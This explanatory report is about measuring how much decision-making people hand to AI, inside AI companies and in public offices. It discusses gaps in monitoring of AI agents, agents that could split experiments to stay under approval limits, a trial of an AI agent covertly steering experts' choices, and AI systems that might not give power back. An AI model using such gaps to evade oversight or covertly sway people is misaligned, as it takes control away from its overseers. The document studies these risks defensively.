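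Surveys can't fully replace such measurements. Sahoo argues that culture shapes the preferences people would use to judge it, so they might not notice or mind a loss of influence. But this claim would be impossible to test if no expression of satisfaction could count as evidence. Researchers can at least check whether people get what they say they want. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music. The company plans to add a switch by the end of the year that removes such music from search results. If many people use the switch and then hear less AI music, their preferences still affect that service, even if AI's share of uploads keeps rising.

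## Measuring delegation inside AI companies

An AI company can trace the origin of much of its own work because its staff and AI agents leave records in code, chat messages and internal documents. Researchers can seldom trace the origin of a phrase or an idea. AI companies have also handed more of their work to AI than most workplaces have. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety lab Apollo Research, reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Decisions about how to build and test a model also affect everyone who later uses it.

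### Six levels of automation

The research institute Epoch AI has proposed a scale of six automation levels (AL) for the tasks that go into developing AI.

| Level | Name | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | No AI | Everything |
| AL1 and AL2 | AI assists | Does the task, with some help from AI |
| AL3 | AI collaborates | Closely directs the AI while it does large parts of the task, makes the decisions and puts the parts together |
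| AL4 | AI leads | Makes a high-level request, supervises, corrects the AI's course and approves the result |
| AL5 | Full autonomy | Nothing |

Suppose a training run has slowed down. At AL3, an engineer asks an agent to test three possible causes, reads the results and chooses the fix. At AL4, the engineer asks the agent to get the run back to full speed, steps in if something goes wrong and approves what the agent did. At AL5, the agent notices the slowdown and fixes it without anyone asking.

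In September 2026, Anthropic applied the scale to its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

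By these ratings, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, which leaves roughly two-thirds at AL3 itself. None of it was at AL5.

Claude was judging its own work, as in Anthropic's usage index. Anthropic could check the ratings by having employees rate a sample of their own tasks without seeing Claude's answers. Written records may also leave out some of what people contribute. A researcher who thinks of an experiment on the way to work and types one line to an agent has made the main decision, but nearly all of the record will show the agent's activity.

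The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how much changed. If 25 of 100 tasks in February were just short of AL4 and the other 75 were well inside AL3, a slight improvement in the agents could raise those 25 to AL4. The share that AI leads would then go from zero to 25%, while the average level would rise only from 3 to 3.25. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. That forecast assumes the remaining tasks will be as easy to hand over as the first 26%.

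Even a perfect rating would not measure AI's share of decisions. At AL4, as in the loan office, that share depends on how often people reject or change the AI's result. At AL3, an agent may make hundreds of small choices that nobody checks. Pistillo and colleagues overlook this in their summary and take the rise to 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment. Later in the paper, they write that people still make those decisions, and the ratings give no reason to think otherwise.

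### More code and more agent hours

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish measures of how much their agents do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives figures for code up to mid-2026, and Pistillo and colleagues cite a newer figure. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) explains the September figure for OpenAI's research organisation. That figure had nearly doubled by November.

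| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 | Over 90% in November 2026 |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much in spring 2026 |
| OpenAI's agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 in September 2026 | 5.7 in November 2026 |

An agent workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of what the agent achieves. A researcher who runs two agents around the clock adds six agent workdays for each day at the office, even if the researcher chose every experiment those agents run. An agent that takes one minute to cancel a colleague's project makes a serious decision but adds almost nothing to the ratio.

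Large searches make the ratio even less informative. Pistillo and colleagues point out that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If all the agents ran throughout, they put in 110,000 agent workdays. The total would be the same whether a mathematician or an agent had picked the problem. The ratio can also rise because computing gets cheaper, agents repeat failed attempts, or some staff leave.

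The share of code written by AI is a limited indicator because it can hardly rise any further. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025 and now exceeds 90%. It can rise by less than ten more points, even if agents later take over every choice about what code the company needs. The volume of code does not translate directly into research either. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, and the company thinks even that was somewhat too high.

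*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) had earlier proposed tracking the capital share of research spending, the part spent on computing rather than people. This measure has the same weakness as agent hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. If a researcher who spends that much costs the company $2,000 a day, the capital share of the work is 92%, but the researcher may still be directing all of it.

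Chan and colleagues also suggest measuring how researchers divide their time, which is more useful. If researchers write less code and spend more time choosing what to study, they have delegated execution but still set the direction. If they also spend less time choosing, either they are choosing faster or agents are choosing for them. A company could find out which by looking at where its recent projects came from. OpenAI's November follow-up to its first *Research acceleration* report includes data on researchers' time.

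OpenAI also measures how often agents succeed. They complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen, but fail three-quarters of complex coding tasks related to running models. These success rates limit how much OpenAI can sensibly delegate, but they don't measure how much it does delegate, because a company might keep people in charge of tasks agents do well or give agents tasks they do badly. The rates also can't be compared with Anthropic's automation levels, although both companies use the same list of tasks.

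### Execution, review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues use the term "handoff" for the gradual delegation of all AI research and development to agents inside AI companies. They divide it into three parts: doing the work, reviewing the agents' work, and making decisions. The companies are close to handing over the work itself and are quickly handing over review, but they have handed over decision-making the least.

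Companies have a commercial reason to keep delegating more work to agents. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and agents can do 80 days of that work ten times faster. With agents, the project takes 28 days, including 20 days of steps that people still do. If agents take over half of those steps at the same speed, the project takes 19 days, and if they take over the rest, it takes 10. The speed-up rises from 3.6 times to 5.3 and then to 10, so the company gains most from removing the last human steps. Anthropic has found that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, according to the same paper.

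Review is the part with the most striking number. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of those it flags. Pistillo and colleagues work backwards from these figures:

**total transcripts = 100,000 ÷ 0.002 to 100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 50 million to 100 million a week**

**share that people review = 50 ÷ 100 million to 50 ÷ 50 million = 0.00005% to 0.0001%**

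This estimate covers only dedicated safety review on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. It excludes the reading of agents' output that staff do in their ordinary work, such as when an engineer checks Claude's code before merging it. Such reading may be far more common than safety review. The paper's summary leaves out this distinction when it puts human review at less than 0.01% of agent activity.

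Reading only a tiny share of transcripts may be enough if the software reliably puts the worst cases among the 50 that people read, since reading more would then add little. But if it fails to flag those cases, people could read all 100,000 flagged transcripts and still miss them. To find out which is the case, a company would have to plant known flaws and count how many get through. A second system blocks actions before agents carry them out. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion actions, or about one in 47,000. That rate could be low because agents seldom try anything dangerous or because the system seldom recognises it when they do.

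Pistillo and colleagues also propose measuring the time from an agent's problematic action to the flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, the software raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person started looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Adding up the three delays shows how long the agent acted without effective control. The total would also reveal an overloaded review team. A team that reviews 50 transcripts a week would need 100 weeks to clear a sudden batch of 5,000 flags, although a company would presumably move more people to the job in an emergency.

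### Who chooses the research

Under decision-making, Pistillo and colleagues distinguish direction-setting (which questions to investigate and which experiments to run) from authorisation (whether to go ahead with something costly, dangerous or hard to reverse). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report, says that people still do both, setting research priorities, judging which ideas to pursue, and deciding whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

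In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, people and AI split the work of setting direction. The project studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers first spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents then worked for a combined 800 hours and closed 97%, though the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents designed every experiment, so AI's share of decisions was 100% when counted by experiments. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which determined what counted as success.

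Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies track direction-setting by publishing the automation level of each category of task and marking any line of research in which AI leads every task. A single total can hide such cases. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. Those 26 could be spread over all ten lines, with people closely involved in each, or they could include every task in two lines and six tasks elsewhere. The total is 26% either way, but in the second case two lines of research already run with people only supervising.

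The other proposed measure is how much computing power agents may allocate at their own discretion, along with their access to training runs and to the tests that models have to pass. Agents need computing power to carry out the research they propose. An agent that can train and test new designs has much more influence over the next model than one that may only make existing code run faster. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic also considers computing power one of the easiest inputs to verify.

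A company would need to report both the limit on what agents can spend on each experiment without approval and the total they spend. If agents can start any experiment that costs less than $10,000, and they start 500 in a month, they could spend nearly $5 million without anyone approving any of them. Agents that coordinate could also split a large experiment into pieces that each fall under the limit. Whether people or agents chose the project also matters. Agents that spend $5 million testing variations of an idea their managers picked have less influence over the company's direction than agents that spend $500,000 on their own ideas.

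### Decisions reserved for people

Measuring authorisation starts with a list of decisions that a company promises never to delegate. Candidates in the paper include starting an expensive training run, releasing a model inside or outside the company, weakening the oversight of agents, and retiring a model. Companies haven't made clear which of these they would never delegate. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for "certain decisions" but hasn't named them. Epoch AI's list of tasks covers choices such as which experiment to run next but omits safety decisions such as whether to relax monitoring.

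A published list has an advantage over the ratios because growth in agent activity alone can't change it. If a company removes an item, it has changed who holds formal authority. But the wording also needs to stay fixed. If people must approve every "large" training run, and the company raises its definition of large from $1 million to $50 million, agents gain a lot of authority without any change to the list.

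People could also be approving these decisions without properly reviewing them. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report how often people override proposals with deliberately planted flaws, and to describe every case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people. None of these figures is available yet, so the claim that people still control the most important choices rests on the companies' own statements.

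According to the paper, companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028, with no people left in any of its three parts. OpenAI's published goal is narrower. By March 2028, it aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. If OpenAI succeeds, it could hand over nearly all the execution while people still make the decisions, so execution and decisions need to be measured separately.

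### What METR could check

The most thorough outside examination of an AI company so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks on the assessment. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers saw performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

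METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. By that estimate, the pace would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. It's also unclear how far the result applies to work without clear right answers, which includes most decisions about what to research.

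The assessment is good evidence that delegating work to agents has sped up Anthropic's research, not just increased its code output. But the pace of research doesn't measure who makes the important choices. Anthropic could double its pace while people still made all of them, or hand them to agents without getting any faster.

METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and describe what kind of evidence was missing, but readers can't judge that evidence for themselves. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR had also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but this check was dropped partway through.

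Readers with access to unpublished material still learned more than the public did. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of the time was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

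Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators could rate a sample of the 15,000 tasks and compare their ratings with Claude's. They could also find out who first proposed each of the company's last ten large training runs, what the person who approved it had read, and whether that person had ever turned one down.

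## Testing whether human approval is real

An approver who has never rejected a proposal may have seen only good ones or may not be reading them, and the signature looks the same either way. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a legal filing that cited court cases that did not exist. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court noticed, though on paper both had checked it. The trial court relied on the cases in an order that an appeals court later vacated.

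An auditor needs evidence of what reviewers do when the AI is wrong. Asking reviewers how much they rely on AI isn't enough, because people often misjudge what influenced them. The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it.

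### What an override rate leaves open

Suppose officials override 2% of an AI system's recommendations. The system may be right 98% of the time, with officials who catch every error. Or it may be wrong 20% of the time, with officials who catch one error in ten. To distinguish these cases, an auditor needs the catch rate (the fraction of the AI's errors that reviewers reject) and the false-alarm rate (the fraction of its correct recommendations that they reject):

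**override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate**

| AI's error rate | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Override rate | Errors approved per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0% | 2% | 1,800 |
| 20% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1,960 |

In the last row, the officials might as well be choosing at random which recommendations to override. Solving for the catch rate gives:

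**catch rate = (override rate − (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate) ÷ error rate**

An office can estimate how often its officials catch the AI's errors, and how often they override correct recommendations, by having experts re-examine some cases without seeing what the AI or the officials decided. Suppose officials overrode 200 of 10,000 recommendations, and the experts find that 150 of the overrides were justified. The experts also check 500 of the 9,800 approvals and find that 25 were wrong, which suggests about 490 wrong approvals overall. The AI therefore made about 640 errors, of which the officials caught 150, or 23%. They also overrode 50 of the roughly 9,360 correct recommendations, a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

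This works only if the experts can establish the right answer. They usually can for a benefit entitlement, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

Review can also make decisions worse. Suppose officials catch half of the AI's errors and wrongly reject 3% of its correct recommendations. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, they fix 500 of every 10,000 decisions and spoil 270. If the AI's error rate falls to 2%, the same officials fix 100 and spoil 294. Overriding less often could then be the right response. Interpreting the trend in override rates that Boudreaux would track therefore requires knowing the AI's error rate.

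### From stopwatches to planted errors

The time a reviewer spends on each case is the easiest evidence to collect. A very short time can show that no real review took place, as with Cigna's claim denials, but a long time doesn't prove that one did, because a file can stay open on a screen while nobody reads it.

An office can set a sensible minimum review time by counting the checks a case needs. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial briefs against company statements. Some of the briefs contained one planted wrong figure. The reviewer caught a third of the errors when it could look up only one line of a statement, and all of them when it could look up nine. People may choose their checks better or worse than this model did, but a reviewer with time for only one of nine checks will probably miss many errors.

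Override rates are more informative when the office separates easy cases from hard ones. If the AI is wrong in 1% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, but officials override 2% of both, they are not responding to its mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a system known to make errors isn't reviewing, "whatever the process document says". A higher override rate in hard cases is encouraging, but officials could also produce it by rejecting anything that looks complicated.

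A more direct test, borrowed earlier from Colorado's draft rules, is to have officials record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. Suppose the benefits office does this for 100 of the terminations its AI proposes. The officials disagree with the AI in 20 cases and then switch to its answer in 15 of those, so the AI has changed 15% of the outcomes. If the same rate held for all 900 terminations in the earlier example, *d* would be 0.15 and AI's share by stake would be 48%, near the bottom of the range from 41% to 88%. This estimate is probably too low, because officials who don't have to record a judgment first may never form one.

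Randomly hiding the AI's proposal avoids this problem. Suppose officials end 95% of claims when they see a proposal to end them, but only 70% when the office hides it. Seeing the proposal changes the outcome in about 25 cases out of 100. The AI may have been right in all 25, so this measures its influence but not whether officials would resist bad advice. To test that, researchers can replace some correct recommendations with wrong ones and count how many of the wrong ones officials follow. In a live system, they must also stop the resulting decisions from taking effect.

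The strongest evidence comes from a seeded-flaw test, in which an office mixes cases with known errors into the normal workload and counts how many the reviewers catch. The reviewers work under ordinary conditions and don't know which cases are tests. The office also has to count how many sound cases they reject, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

### How many errors to plant

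Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 50 planted errors, or 24%. Because 50 is a small number, the true catch rate could be quite different. For a proportion *p* and a sample of *n*, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval:

**(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)**

With *p* = 0.24 and *n* = 50, the interval runs from about 14% to 37%. The office can be fairly sure its reviewers miss most errors of this kind, but it can't tell whether they catch one in three or one in seven.

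Detecting a decline takes many more cases. The table gives the number of planted errors needed in each of two years for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

| Fall in the catch rate | Planted errors needed each year |
|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 79 |
| 24% to 12% | 157 |
| 80% to 70% | 291 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,091 |

An office that plants 50 errors a year will therefore notice a collapse in its reviewers' vigilance but could easily miss a slow decline, which matters most for gradual disempowerment. These figures also assume that the planted cases are independent. If five people review all the cases, one careless reviewer can account for most of the misses, so the office will need a larger sample spread over more people.

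### Fake guns and test samples

Airports already run seeded-flaw tests on a large scale. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the security officer is supposed to flag it. *Aviation Security* (2016), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that American airports must check officers' results every month and retrain anyone who falls below a target. At many European airports, officers who score too low must also pass an image test before they return to work.

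*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats. These fake threats also train the officers. People searching for something very rare become less inclined to report it, and the fake threats make finds more common and give officers regular feedback. Errors are also rare for people reviewing an accurate AI, so planting some might keep them alert. But the catch rate would then describe reviewers who get regular practice, and an office that doesn't plant errors might do worse.

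The planted images have to be realistic, but many aren't. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of them. By the officers' ratings, 34% were visibly artificial or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it placed the threat in a bag. An officer who learns to spot bad image editing can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

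American clinical laboratories have to analyse samples whose contents the test organiser knows but they don't. According to MediaLab, a training provider, a laboratory must test these samples along with its regular patient load and the same number of times as patients' samples, and must not send them to another laboratory. Staff still know which samples are tests. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* mentions anecdotal reports of laboratories stopping other work to concentrate on them.

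Forensic laboratories have tried to keep staff from recognizing test cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman et al., 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center makes up cases that mimic real ones and submits them through the usual channels. A benefits office could do the same with invented claimants, as long as their files have the same gaps and untidy documents as real ones.

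AI companies have planted failures to test their automated monitors, but apparently not to test the people who review what the monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues note that Apollo Research, their own organisation, has run such tests on monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. No one has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

### How people respond to wrong advice

Most of the evidence on deference comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave people bad recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using and questioning AI, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.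 Half the doctors got recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases.

Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 20. If the errors had no effect on the three sound cases, the gap in the three flawed ones would be about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have without AI.

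Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic trial on experts' research decisions, in which an AI agent had covert instructions to favour one option. People chose that option 86% of the time. To measure the agent's influence, we would also need to know how often they would have chosen it anyway.

Experience seems to help, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, so the radiologists faced far more errors than a hospital would normally tolerate.

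*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that more experienced pathology professionals relied less on AI, while time pressure made AI influence their judgments more. Experienced people may also ignore good advice, so relying less isn't always better. Professional training may matter too. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the American military academy West Point followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 8% of easy identification tasks, compared with 18% for the general public.

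Some deference has nothing to do with AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by people, some of it labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy regardless of the label. An office that wants to know whether AI has weakened its review should therefore run the same test on proposals from junior staff.

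Review can also work well. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of the medical AI system AMIE, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of its responses. They caught most of the hallucinations, and cardiologists and AI together made fewer errors overall. The true rate may be higher than 6.5%, because the cardiologists could report only what they noticed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely and incorrect advice pushed accuracy below the professionals' baseline. Whether AI with human review outperforms an unaided person therefore depends on both the reviewer and how often the AI is wrong.

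### Why a good score can mislead

Reviewers may behave differently when they suspect a test. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had local staff covertly test airport checkpoints by sending people through with forbidden items. In 2015, it hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and officers did worse, according to GAO. TSA officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret, and several airports had trouble finding testers the officers wouldn't recognise. A catch rate from an office's own test may likewise be too high, especially if managers benefit from a good result.

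A second weakness is that people can plant only the errors they think of. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where the researcher had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A benefits office that plants only wrong sums could similarly overestimate how well its officials notice a missing hospital letter. It is also unclear how closely Litvak's errors resemble those in real papers. An office can reduce this problem by basing its planted errors on successful appeals, though that still leaves out errors that nobody has discovered.

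Even a reviewer who spots an error may not be able to change the outcome. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that planted errors don't test institutional incentives, such as an organisation's reluctance to act because of legal liability. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements that only look like control "fictional human oversight", and says reviewers need expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection by their organisation. Liu and Xu also give the example of algorithms that override people's adjustments.

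Suppose officials notice 60% of planted errors, report 70% of those, and get managers to act on half of their reports. Only 21% of the errors lead to a different outcome (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5). If the office counts every error an official notices as caught, its catch rate will overstate human influence by nearly three times. Planted cases should therefore run until just before a decision takes effect.

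The airport tests also illustrate this problem. After 2015, TSA inspectors submitted nine security weaknesses found in covert tests to a new process for fixing them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that the process had not formally resolved any of them by September 2018. Officials sometimes took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible.

### Making review harder to fake

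The best-supported remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance. Explanations from the AI can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out from scratch. A link to the payslip behind a calculation is therefore probably more useful than a fluent paragraph defending the result.

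Organisations can also make disagreeing with an AI as easy as agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. Many offices similarly require a written reason for an override but only a click for an approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reasons for both, auditing a sample of agreements, and limiting workloads so that reviewers have time to think. Written reasons are weaker evidence of real review if the reviewer can ask an AI to write them.

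Reviewers also have to remain able to do the work themselves. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes regular practice without AI and periodic tests of how many planted errors reviewers catch unaided. If they catch fewer over time, the office is losing the skill it would need to take decisions back from AI.

These measures use up some of the time AI saves. Suppose an official needs 20 minutes to decide a case alone and 5 minutes to check the AI's proposal. Checking 1,000 proposals takes 83 hours, while deciding the same cases alone takes 333. If officials decide a random tenth of the cases alone and check the AI's proposals in the rest, the total is 108 hours. The extra 25 hours keep officials in practice and give the office 100 independent judgments to compare with the AI's.

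## Measuring human influence directly

Planted errors show whether an official can stop a wrong decision, but not how much influence people have over a whole institution or how many outcomes a citizen can still bring about. Some researchers have tried to measure that influence directly. Moon and Boudreaux's model for RAND identifies which groups can settle a collective choice. Computer scientists have proposed formulas for an individual's power, and researchers have studied conversations with Claude for signs that people are losing control of their own judgment.

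### Who can settle a vote

Moon and Boudreaux draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. On a five-member committee with majority rule, any group of three or more is decisive, which makes 16 decisive coalitions. Only the ten groups of exactly three are minimal.

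The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many people and AI systems they contain. Influence can shift when people lose their places in the deciding group, when AI systems gain places, or when AI shapes which options reach the people who decide.

The table shows what happens if AI systems replace the committee's members one at a time.

| AI members | AI's share of seats | Minimal coalitions with only people | Minimal coalitions with only AI |
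|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 0 | 1 |

AI's share of seats rises evenly, so tracking only seats would miss how early people lose most of their influence. The first replacement removes six of the ten ways in which people could win without an AI vote. After the second, the three remaining people have to be unanimous to win without one. After the third, people can't win without AI support, and the AI members no longer need a human vote.

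The minimal coalitions have three members throughout, so their size would not reveal the change either. Their size is a more useful metric when people leave and nobody replaces them. If two of five human members leave, any two of the remaining three can decide. Every coalition is still human, but a decision takes two people instead of three.

The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be one AI system or a human dictator. Read literally, the description also fits a committee of five people who must agree unanimously, because the only decisive coalition is then the whole committee. Whether the end state is alarming therefore depends on who belongs to the coalition.

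In the RAND interview, Boudreaux explains why people might be unable to leave an end state that AI controls. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly. The committee has the first problem once it has three AI members, since removing them would require at least one of their votes.

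Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters such as military decisions. The exact level matters a lot. Requiring at least one person in every decisive coalition would allow two AI members on the committee, even though people could then win on their own only if they all agreed. Requiring two people would allow just one AI member.

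### What the coalition count assumes

To apply the model, an analyst needs to know who takes part in each kind of decision, which of them are AI systems, and what rule turns their votes into a result. A company board has written rules for this, but a market has no fixed membership or vote, so the analyst would have to invent both before counting coalitions.

A simple count also treats members as independent, but two AI members that run on the same model might always vote the same way. If the three people on the committee each vote at random, the AI pair is on the winning side 88% of the time, because it loses only when all three people oppose it. If all five members voted independently at random, each would be on the winning side 69% of the time.

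People may not be independent either. If two of five human members always vote as an AI assistant suggests, all ten minimal coalitions are formally human, but only one consists entirely of people who decide for themselves. An analyst would have to test for nominal review before classifying anyone's vote as human. Boudreaux told RAND that his team is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making. These audits could include such tests.

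### Choosing what the chooser sees

Agenda control is the hardest of the three pathways to notice, because people don't see the options that AI has left out. If an AI system cuts 100 job applicants to five and a recruiter picks one of them, a count of final choices would put AI's share at zero, because the recruiter made the final choice.

Yet the system may be able to determine the result. If the recruiter always picks the most experienced person on the shortlist, the system can get a particular applicant hired by listing that person with four less experienced ones. It could do this for 96 of the 100 applicants, all but the four least experienced. A system can have a large effect without intending to, for example if it ranks applicants by something the recruiter doesn't care about.

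An analyst can include agenda control in the coalition model by counting the AI system as a member. An applicant gets the job only if the system shortlists them and the recruiter picks them, so the minimal coalition is one AI system and one person. But the coalition would be the same if the system removed only five of the 100 applicants, so the analyst also needs to measure how much difference the shortlist makes.

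An employer could do this by adding five randomly chosen rejected applicants to each shortlist, without telling the recruiter which they are. If the recruiter picks a rejected applicant half the time, the system's shortlist is no better than a random one by the recruiter's standards.

A low rate is harder to interpret, because the recruiter sees only five of the 95 rejected applicants. Suppose each rejected applicant independently has a 1% chance of being better, in the recruiter's view, than everyone on the shortlist. The recruiter would then prefer a rejected applicant in only about 5% of tests, but if they read all 95 rejected files, they would find a better applicant for about 60% of jobs.

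### Counting the outcomes a person can bring about

The coalition model starts with a group and its rules, but other researchers start with one person and ask what that person could make happen. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes a measure of this kind that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. Salge and colleagues point out that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, because it gives them more options.

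Empowerment expresses this in bits, the unit of information:

**empowerment = the maximum of I(actions; later observations)**

*I* stands for mutual information, which is how much someone could learn about one thing by knowing the other. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose between actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the person can tell apart.

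A benefit claimant who can bring about four outcomes, depending on what she files, has 2 bits of empowerment. If the office will refuse her whatever she files, she has none. Errors also reduce empowerment. A claimant who can choose between two outcomes has 1 bit if the office always carries out her choice, but only 0.53 bits if it does the opposite 10% of the time. If it does the opposite 50% of the time, her choice makes no difference and her empowerment is zero.

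Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the average ability to achieve a range of goals. They wanted to know whether AI agents would tend to seek power, but the definition can also apply to people:

**power = the average over goals of (1 − γ) ÷ γ × (V − R)**

For each goal, V is the highest total value the person can achieve from their present situation, and R is the value of that situation. Subtracting R avoids crediting people for value they already have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later outcomes count.

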